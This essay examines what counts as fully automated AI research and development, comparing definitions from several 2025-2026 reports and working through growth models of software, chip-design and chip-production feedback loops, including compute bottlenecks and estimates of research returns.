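# Where AI research and development begins and ends in claims of full automation

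## What AI research and development consists of, and why its edge is disputed

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of developing and improving AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models now give a growing share of that work to the models, and people in and around those companies talk about when AI research will be "fully automated". They often mean different things by the phrase because they disagree about what counts as AI research.

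Suppose that a few years from now two people visit a laboratory where AI systems pick the research questions, write the code, run the experiments and train the next model. Both report that AI research is fully automated, although a woman in purchasing still orders the chips. The first visitor knows this and stands by the report, because she doesn't consider buying chips to be research. The second had assumed that AI systems ordered the chips too, and withdraws the report on learning that they don't. The visitors agree about what happens in the laboratory but disagree about whether full automation of AI research includes buying chips, so a second visit wouldn't settle the disagreement.

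### The ordinary pipeline

Hardly anyone disputes what the core of AI research and development is. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes statistics that companies and governments could track, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as a technique that might raise performance or a suspected cause of some odd behaviour, and decide which to pursue. Second, they design experiments to test the ideas. This stage also includes writing and debugging code and generating or collecting datasets. Third, they run the experiments. Sometimes they only need to start a program and wait, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and people watch it for signs of failure and use rules of thumb to intervene when something looks wrong. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

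This definition covers safety and security research as well as research that makes models more capable. So if AI systems did all of a laboratory's capability work but people still did the safety work, the laboratory would not have fully automated its AI R&D. Chan and colleagues also treat automation as a matter of degree, ranging from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every stage of the research.

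All four stages of the pipeline need computers, but none of them includes acquiring the computers. The paper proposes tracking how companies distribute their computing power and how much of their R&D spending goes to capital instead of labour, but only as signs of how far automation has gone.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, draw the edge further out. Their report came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, and it defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Among its examples are designing and manufacturing better hardware, as far as this contributes to better AI. By that definition some of the work in a chip factory is AI R&D. (And safety research that leaves capabilities where they were is, read to the letter, not.)

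But the report doesn't apply this boundary consistently. Its breakdown of AI R&D tasks lists what research scientists and research engineers do, and puts raising money, buying or renting hardware, and managing that hardware among the "other functions" on which the whole process depends. Yet its ladder of skills that tests of AI systems could measure places chip design and the management of computer clusters on the lowest rung of AI R&D itself. One of its future scenarios also counts running data centers as part of full automation. In that scenario, AI systems write the code and run the experiments, but "full automation is not achieved", partly because they can't operate data centers.

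Toner and colleagues say that there is no widely accepted picture of the activities that make up AI research and development, so it would be unfair to put disagreement over its boundaries down to carelessness. They also found that workshop participants easily talked past each other, which they attribute to differing mental models of how automation will proceed. Differing ideas of what there is to automate would have the same effect.

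A third definition broadens AI R&D in another direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts safety assessments and deployment decisions among the functions of AI R&D. It defines the handoff to AI as complete once AI agents develop their own successors without human direction, execution, review or authorization. This is very strict about people inside the company, since a single executive's signature on a release would leave the handoff incomplete. But the definition doesn't cover people outside the company, or mention chips, building sites or money, so a company could meet it while thousands of electricians and factory workers worked on its next data center.

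These definitions can't be ordered from narrow to broad with each containing the one before. The Apollo definition includes the release decision but omits the chip factory, while the Georgetown definition includes the factory but omits the release decision.

### Twelve steps from one model to the next

It helps, then, to have a list that is longer than anyone's definition. Take a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and follow what has to happen before its successor goes into use:

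1. Choose ideas: decide which questions and techniques deserve time and computing power.
2. Write code for experiments, for training and for the tools around them.
3. Gather text: collect and clean the human writing from which the model learns.
4. Buy expert feedback: pay people with special knowledge to write examples and judge answers.
5. Run experiments, from small tests up to the main training run.
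6. Keep the cluster working: find and fix faults in the thousands of linked machines that do the training.
7. Design chips.
8. Make chips.
9. Build and power a site to house them.
10. Raise money to pay for all this.
11. Evaluate the model: test what it can do and how safely it behaves.
12. Decide on its use: release it, restrict it or hold it back.

The order is approximate. A company needs money before it can do most of the rest, and it will be building one site while it trains models at another.

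A *narrow boundary* counts only choosing ideas, working on algorithms and code, running experiments, and producing machine-made data, such as text that a model writes to train its successor. It excludes text and judgments that people supply, and takes the stock of chips as given. A *broad boundary* also counts the work that supplies chips, buildings, power and money.

Some steps do not fit clearly under either the narrow or the broad description of AI research and development. Keeping the cluster working requires both restarting software and replacing parts by hand. Evaluating a model is much like running any other experiment until someone has to decide what the result permits. The decision on a model's use is an exercise of authority that produces neither code nor chips, so a speaker who has chosen the narrow or broad description still has to say whether it includes that decision.

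*Full automation* then means that AI systems do all the work inside the boundary the speaker has stated. A *residual human step* is one that people still perform once AI systems do all that work. The first visitor to the laboratory draws a narrow boundary, so the woman in purchasing performs a residual human step. The second visitor's broad boundary includes her work, which means full automation hasn't happened.

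### Good's argument and the missing factory

The meaning of "fully automated" matters largely because of an argument by I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

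This is the original statement of a *feedback loop* in AI, in which better AI improves an input to AI development, which produces still better AI. It is hard to fault as an argument about design, because if designing machines takes intelligence and a machine has more of it than anyone, the machine will be the better designer.

A better design has to be built before it becomes a better machine. Someone has to make the parts, assemble them, find a building and a power supply, and pay for it all. Good's statement goes from "could design" to "explosion" without mentioning any of these steps. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That remark leaves out the same steps, and people might still have a great deal to build even if they never needed to invent anything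 again.

B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. But his estimate covers only the first ultraintelligent machine. An intelligence explosion requires many more, and the argument for it includes neither the cost of those later machines nor the time needed to build them.

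A present-day reader may not notice the gap, because a new AI model can often run on the same chips as the old one, so "better machines" can mean better software. But Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and an improved design for such a machine might well require new circuitry. The missing factory is therefore a larger omission in his essay than it would be in one written now.

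Recent authors have closed the gap by specifying which loop they mean. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an *intelligence explosion* as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on advances in software, which they define as data, algorithms, code and research processes, rather than hardware. They do so because AI systems are quickly getting better at software work, and because a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. They acknowledge that hardware advances could also contribute, since AI already helps design chips and might one day speed up the robotics needed to automate chip production.

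### What AI can do, and how fast progress will go

So far "fully automated" has had two uses: describing what AI systems can do, and stating or hinting at how that will affect the speed of progress. A boundary for AI research and development can be right for only one of these uses.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains a clear example of the first kind, a capability claim. The company, which develops the Claude models, writes that its current trend, taken far enough and "given enough compute" (computing power), points to an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic therefore takes the whole supply of chips as given. This is reasonable for a capability claim, because a system that can do every research task on the machines it has is remarkable even if it doesn't obtain those machines itself.

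For a claim about speed, the same boundary may leave out what matters most. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new generation of models takes twelve months, nine for research and three waiting for new hardware. If AI systems make the research ten times as fast, it takes 0.9 months, but the wait still takes three, so the next generation arrives after 3.9 months. Progress is then about three times as fast, not ten. Even infinitely fast research would make it only four times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science. If a fraction *p* of the time goes to work that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

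If the factory needs three months to deliver the chips, an AI purchasing agent will wait as long as the woman in purchasing did. Her presence does count against full automation under a broad definition of AI research and development, as the second visitor said, but replacing her would hardly speed anything up.

The wait for hardware counts toward the total only if the next generation needs new hardware. If better software on the old chips is enough, the three months drop out, and the narrow boundary fits the speed claim after all. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether software is enough mixed. They write that the limited data suggest an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and that it is unclear whether they do.

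A boundary can also be too strict for a claim about speed. If a chief executive spends one afternoon approving each new model, the handoff is incomplete in the Apollo sense, but the approval delays each model by only an afternoon. AI can also accelerate development without full automation of any kind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an investigation that METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, published on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a capability index, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but even the bottom of the interval is a large speed-up. Human researchers were still in control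 throughout, worked at every stage of the pipeline, and mostly used the models as assistants.

AI systems can also take over more of the research while progress slows. In a possible future that Toner and colleagues call "fizzle", the automated share of the work keeps rising, but capabilities level off early because the same inputs no longer produce enough new results. It would then be a mistake to infer faster progress from the rising share of automated work, wherever one drew the boundary of AI research and development.

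Some economists have defined a claim about the speed of progress without referring to full automation. Chan and colleagues quote a definition of "self-sustaining acceleration" under which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any *growth* in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A laboratory could meet that condition while still using all of its existing staff and chips.

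Where the boundary of AI research is drawn also affects forecasts of how fast AI progress will accelerate. These forecasts depend heavily on the *returns to research effort*, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A common stand-in for effort is the number of different people who have published papers in a field, so somebody has to decide what the field includes. As Chan and colleagues point out, a field drawn too narrowly leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also drove the progress, and one drawn too broadly counts people who contributed little. The error cancels only if the number of people publishing grew at the same rate inside and outside the chosen field. If neighbouring fields that were left out grew faster, the estimate understates the growth in effort, which makes both the returns and the forecast acceleration too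 high.

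## Which inputs AI work can add to, and which stay fixed

AI development needs researchers, software, data, chips, buildings, electricity and money. As AI systems take over more of the work, they add to the stock of some of these inputs but not to others. Growth economists pay close attention to that difference, and it gives a test for drawing the boundary in a claim about speed. Inputs whose stock grows through AI work are *accumulable* and belong inside the feedback loop, while the rest are *fixed* and belong outside it.

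An input is fixed if AI work doesn't make it larger than it would otherwise be, even if it grows for other reasons. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If people design the chips, build the factories and provide the money, that growth would continue without any AI researchers, and chips would be a fixed input however fast the stock grew.

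### Why it matters whether labour accumulates

In an economy that makes everything with machines and workers, doubling the machines less than doubles output, because the same workers have twice as many machines to run. Each further round of investment adds less. If machines can do the workers' jobs as well, labour is no longer a fixed input, because factories can add to it by building more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles everything that production needs (leaving aside land and ore), so output also doubles and can pay for the next doubling.

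Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the later literature and found the result robust for production, where growth rises dramatically if machines can make more machines. They are less sure about research. Automating it would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

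Ideas get harder to find as research advances. Charles Jones included this in a 1995 model of innovation that several recent models of AI progress build on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains that, in Jones's model, even steady exponential progress requires a growing number of researchers. Jones attributed the steady progress of the past to a growing population. Over the long run, technology also helped the population grow, because more people had more ideas and those ideas helped feed more people. Ord recounts a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

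That loop has weakened. The economist Wim Naudé notes that theory now predicts stagnation, as population growth slows and eventually turns negative. He lists a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, among the sources for the claim that AI could counter this stagnation and even bring growth of 30% a year or more.

AI systems that do research would restore Kremer's loop at a far higher speed, because new researchers would not have to be born and educated. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues estimate how many such systems one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models wrote about 500,000 tokens per attempt on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million full-time researchers,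 and Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. They assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones. Even the low end of the range, two million, is far more than the thousands of researchers at the leading companies. Doubling the software's efficiency would double the workforce on the same chips.

### The software loop

Chan and colleagues put this loop into one equation. Write A for software quality and E for effective research labour:

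dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) · E^λ. If E is constant and β is above zero, growth slows as software improves.

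Under full automation, E no longer depends on the number of people. If all software progress consists of running the same AI systems with less compute, software that is twice as good supports twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. For the case where all progress consists of training more capable systems on the same chips, Chan and colleagues also assume that effective labour rises in proportion to A, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases, replacing E with kA makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

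The same ratio connects r to history. If software and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, software's rate is λ/β times that of effort. This is why, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, people using the conventional model can infer from past growth whether the loop would explode. If algorithms improved faster than research inputs grew, r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. His r and that of Chan and colleagues both cross 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they are different numbers.)

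For an example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, from recent estimates of how fast software improvements cut the compute needed for training. A tenfold growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

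4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point a year of progress at the original speed would take about five weeks. The model then predicts infinitely many further doublings within the following two months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes progress would become infinite, but argues that the model could still be useful if it accurately described a large part of the growth.

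The numbers for λ and β are averages of the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill give for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at about 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third lies wholly above 1, so in the other two subfields the data are compatible with a fully automated loop that slows down.

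The value λ = 1.40 is also odd. Other modellers, including Ord, assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would bring r to 0.99, just under the threshold, but λ can't simply be changed alone, because re-estimating the model with λ capped would presumably change β too. Still, a tenfold acceleration in 17 months shouldn't carry much weight when it depends on researchers helping one another this much.

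Chan and colleagues give a likely reason why estimates of r might be too high. The estimates come from years in which compute grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are only useful at large scale. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from greater compute. They also give reasons why r might be higher, such as the improvements made after a model's initial training, which most estimates leave out.

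Replacing E with kA also assumes that AI systems can do all the research. Until they can, human researchers are a fixed input, and running more copies of the same AI doesn't help with tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology, with one parameter for how much AI research a given amount of compute yields and another for how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The tasks in this model are complements, meaning that a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The model leaves out limits on experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas.

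### The same loop on a fixed stock of chips

Chan and colleagues leave those limits out of their equation too, for simplicity. Putting them back takes a small change. (The calculation is an illustration that borrows their numbers. They don't make it themselves.) Let research effort combine labour E and experiment compute C in the form E^a · C^(1−a), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The labour share a lies between 0 and 1, and a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by a%. The equation becomes

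dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (E^a · C^(1−a))^λ.

If E grows in proportion to A while C stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(aλ−β). Acceleration now requires aλ > β, where λ > β was enough before. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the labour share has to be above 1.01/1.40, or about 0.72. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the results are:

| Labour share a | aλ − β | Second doubling takes | Speed is tenfold after |
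|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 3.4 months | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 4.2 months | 55 months |
| 0.72 | about 0 | 4.5 months | never |
| 0.5 | −0.31 | 5.6 months | never |
| 1/3 | −0.54 | 6.6 months | never |

In the row for 0.8, reaching tenfold speed takes about 30 doublings, which means software a billion times better than at the start. Chan and colleagues expect progress to reach computational and physical limits eventually, and a billionfold improvement may not be possible.

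Some evidence supports the last row. If a company buys its inputs in the cheapest effective mix, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is far below 0.72. But the estimate covers the full cost of models, including final training runs, and labour may make up a larger share of spending on research alone.

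A Cobb-Douglas function still makes the optimistic assumption that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Suppose instead that every idea needs a test on the cluster, and that the cluster can run a hundred tests a month. Better researchers will choose better tests, but once the hundred most useful tests are running, another million AI researchers have nothing to run. C then sets a ceiling on research effort, and the growth rate falls as A^(−β) however many AI researchers there are.

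How soon fixed compute slows progress depends on how strongly labour and compute complement each other. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a fairly mild case, in which unlimited superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold at today's level of compute. At that maximum speed, a year of progress would take 12 days, though diminishing returns would continue to slow growth below it. Complementary inputs therefore don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months, but they do rule out one that keeps accelerating.

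### What four companies spent on people and compute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used company spending to investigate whether labour can replace compute. When chips become cheap relative to salaries, a company that can easily swap one for the other will shift heavily towards chips, while a company that needs them in set proportions will hardly change its mix. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures the strength of this response. For the Cobb-Douglas function, where σ = 1, Whitfill and Wu derive the condition aλ > β in different notation. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and λ > β is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and an explosion requires a negative β, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. With a negative β, an unchanging team of human researchers could also set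 off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts come from the data firm PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and from job postings and salary websites otherwise. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company had probably been using. They had almost no data on research compute itself. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

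They then estimated σ twice. The first estimate counts all compute equally, whatever the size of the experiments it is used for. It gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other, and a software explosion looks possible. The second estimate instead counts the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments produces no progress.

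The estimates differ because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment of nearly their size rose faster than wages. Measured by experiments, companies were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labor.

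Better software doesn't obviously solve the problem. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, points out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could become progressively faster. That is true of an experiment of a given size. But if an experiment has to resemble the next frontier model to be informative, better algorithms enlarge both in the same proportion, and the number of useful experiments doesn't change. That number would rise if AI systems became better than human researchers at predicting large-scale results from small tests, but Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill doesn't improve.

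It is hard to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but they note that if it were correctly specified, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The assumption about research compute is a bigger problem for the second. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company has enough for exactly a third of a frontier-size experiment every year, so the input whose effect they want to measure never varies. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

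A constant error in the ratio would do little harm, but a change in the ratio over the years would do more. People outside the companies don't seem to know the ratio well for any year. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

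### When AI work pays for the chips

Neither estimate lets AI work add to the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues start with the same restriction but later drop it. Their definition of *self-sustaining acceleration*, which Chan and colleagues quote, holds constant the "exogenous" inputs, meaning those whose amounts come from outside the model. Training compute is one of these inputs, so the definition excludes any effect of AI work on the number of chips.

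Their condition combines two ways that better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms. Existing discoveries directly make the next ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and the systems then do more research. Each step has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of the steps in each way, then add the results. If the total is above 1, algorithms that are 1% better speed up the discovery of new ones by more than 1%, and progress accelerates.

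They also apply the condition to real numbers, after rearranging it into three factors whose product must exceed 1. They set the first factor, the return to research, at 1, based on rough evidence that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. (That is lower than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and research effort here includes compute.) They put the third, the response of capabilities to better algorithms, at 6.5 when they measure capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI systems. The second factor, the increase in research effort from one more point on the index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

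For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even if the whole gain were real and had come over those 16 points, it would average only about 9% a point. That average is below the threshold, but if the entire gain had come in the last nine points, each would have been worth about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is increasing.

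Cunningham and colleagues then add compute to the feedback loop. More capable AI earns more money, the money buys chips, and the chips make AI more capable still. The mathematics is the same whether the money is one company's revenue or the output of a whole economy. Training compute, which the definition had excluded, becomes a stock that AI work enlarges. One of the new loops doesn't pass through research, so a narrow boundary around research would miss it. AI systems that never improved an algorithm could in principle accelerate AI progress by earning enough to pay for ever more computers. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

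Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their "innovation network" model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

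Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition as a matrix, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each accumulable input. Each entry is the percentage by which additions to one stock rise when another stock is 1% larger. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. In an invented example with only two stocks, software and chips, 1% more software raises additions to software by 0.8% and additions to chips by 0.3%, while 1% more chips raises additions to chips by 0.7% and additions to software by 0.3%. Neither stock can sustain acceleration by itself, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. But if software grows by 1% and chips by 0.85%, additions to software rise by about 1.05% and additions to chips by about 0.89%. Growth in both accelerates because additions to each stock rise by a slightly larger percentage than the stock itself. The ratio between those two percentages,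 about 1.05 for both stocks, is the largest eigenvalue.

Someone who studied this economy but put chips outside the boundary would have found 0.8 and concluded that progress would slow, which would be correct for software alone.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with numbers based on trends in AI progress. Automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity (growth without limit in the model) within six years. Humans still do nearly all the work in those other sectors, yet the sectors are part of the explosion. An input can therefore belong inside the loop long before AI systems do all the work of producing it. Automating a job also doesn't always increase the supply of an input. Replacing a purchasing employee with an AI agent, for example, wouldn't produce one more chip.

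### One year or ten

Whether AI work can add to an input depends on the period a claim covers. Chip designs that AI systems improve this spring won't add to this summer's computing power, because factories and data centers take years to build. Forethought treats software, chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops because their delays differ. For a claim about the next twelve months, chips are a fixed input. Over ten years, AI systems could help design chips, earn the money for them and perhaps build the factories, so leaving chips out of a ten-year claim would be hard to justify.

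Whether human labour is a fixed input also depends on the period considered. It could grow over the million years Kremer studies, because technology supported a growing population, but it is fixed over the 17 months of Chan and colleagues' example.

How long chips must be held fixed sometimes depends on the result of the calculation. With a labour share of 1, the loop reaches tenfold speed in 17 months, and holding chips fixed for that long is a fair approximation. With a labour share of 0.8, it takes 55 months. By then a new data center might well have opened with money that AI systems had earned, and the assumption of fixed chips would no longer hold. A slow software loop is therefore poor evidence that AI progress as a whole will be slow, because it gives other inputs time to start growing. The six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues are long enough for that.

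Over short periods, reassigning chips can look like accumulating them. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. This large increase in one input to research required no new chips. But a share can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth soon runs out unless total research compute grows too.

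Inputs can accumulate over a longer period, but they won't necessarily do so. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* showing that local opposition caused at least 20 American data-center projects to fall through in the first three months of 2026. In such places, AI companies may be unable to build even if they have the chips and the money.

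## Forethought's three feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production

An AI company can change its software in days, while a chip factory takes years to build. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill start from this difference in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) and split Good's feedback loop into three. In the *software loop*, AI systems improve algorithms, data and anything else that makes AI better without more computing power. In the *chip technology loop*, AI systems work out how to make each chip more powerful. In the *chip production loop*, AI systems and robots make more chips.

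Full automation means something different in each loop. For the software loop, AI systems have to do the work of all the technical staff at companies such as OpenAI, which comes close to the narrow boundary. For chip technology, they have to do the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures them, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on them. For chip production, machines have to mine the raw materials, transport them, build the factories and run them. Forethought attaches rough numbers to each loop:

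| Loop | Main delay in one round | Room for improvement | Chance of acceleration, this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Trillionfold | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, many more to print the chips | Millionfold | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 100,000-fold | 80% | 90% |

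The room for improvement is how many times a loop could multiply *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for how well software uses it) before reaching physical limits. The percentages assume that AI systems have already taken over the work and that neither regulation nor war interferes.

The trillionfold figure for software has two parts. Davidson and his co-authors suppose that the first AI as good as top human experts takes about 10^29 calculations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10^24, so matching the brain's learning efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. They then allow another factor of ten million for going beyond the brain, though this estimate is very uncertain. For chips, they expect only about a hundredfold improvement from the current kind of technology. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency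 of ordinary computing. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold on the energy available on Earth, and another billionfold if solar collectors in space captured all the sun's energy.

Forethought expects AI systems to take over software first. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it and generate the training data. Chip research is harder for AI companies to learn because specialists at other companies pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. The tasks are also more varied, and hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world. Forethought expects chip production to come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

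Physical experiments complicate the middle loop, chip technology. Forethought calls this loop virtual because it counts only the cognitive work, so technicians could still be running the experiments and fitting new equipment into factories after AI systems had automated the whole loop. These residual human steps would be slow. The delays also vary a lot within the loop. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, but when ASML improves its machines, somebody has to build and install them first. Forethought admits that three is a somewhat arbitrary number of loops.

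### How a later explosion can happen without the first

AI systems keep improving software when they start designing chips, so the loops' effects combine. Forethought therefore distinguishes three intelligence explosions. A *software intelligence explosion* needs only the software loop, an *AI-technology explosion* needs the software and chip technology loops, and a *full-stack explosion* needs all three.

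Even if software alone doesn't produce an explosion, chip design and chip production still could. If software progress slows because each doubling in quality takes more research than the previous one made possible, better chips can still run more AI researchers without a new algorithm. Historically, each doubling of research inputs to computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Forethought expects fewer when counting only cognitive inputs, but still more than one.

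Chip production depends even less on new ideas. Once robots can build robots, doubling the number of robots doubles production, and any improvement in their design would increase it further. Scarce raw materials could reduce the return on adding robots, though Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

The percentages in the table show how much this matters. Assume that adding a loop never turns acceleration into a slowdown. Then the 75% for an AI-technology explosion contains the 50% for software alone, and the other 25 points are cases in which software alone would have slowed. So if the software loop does turn out to be too weak, chip technology still has a 25 in 50 chance, or 50%, of making progress accelerate. For all three loops together the chance is 40 in 50, or 80%. (Forethought doesn't make this calculation, and it is no more reliable than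 the rough guesses that go into it.)

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, only the full stack accelerates, starting at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion improves effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and the slower explosions follow. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so there is no noticeable pause. They write that there has been little strategic thinking about the first two scenarios, in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

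### The case for software alone

Daniel Eth and Davidson argue for a software explosion in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They call systems that could fully automate AI research and development ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". An ASARA doesn't have to make or buy chips. They argue that such systems would set off the software loop, which accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

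Forethought takes its central figure for r, 1.2, and its range, 0.4 to 3.6, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A LessWrong reader objected that much of that paper rests on guesses, and that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI laboratories. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the numbers look better supported than they are. Because the range is so wide and 1 is well inside it, it supports little more than Forethought's 50%.

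One of two further obstacles Eth and Davidson consider is the compute needed for experiments, which *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* ranks among the strongest objections. They reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this doesn't apply to experiments close to frontier scale.

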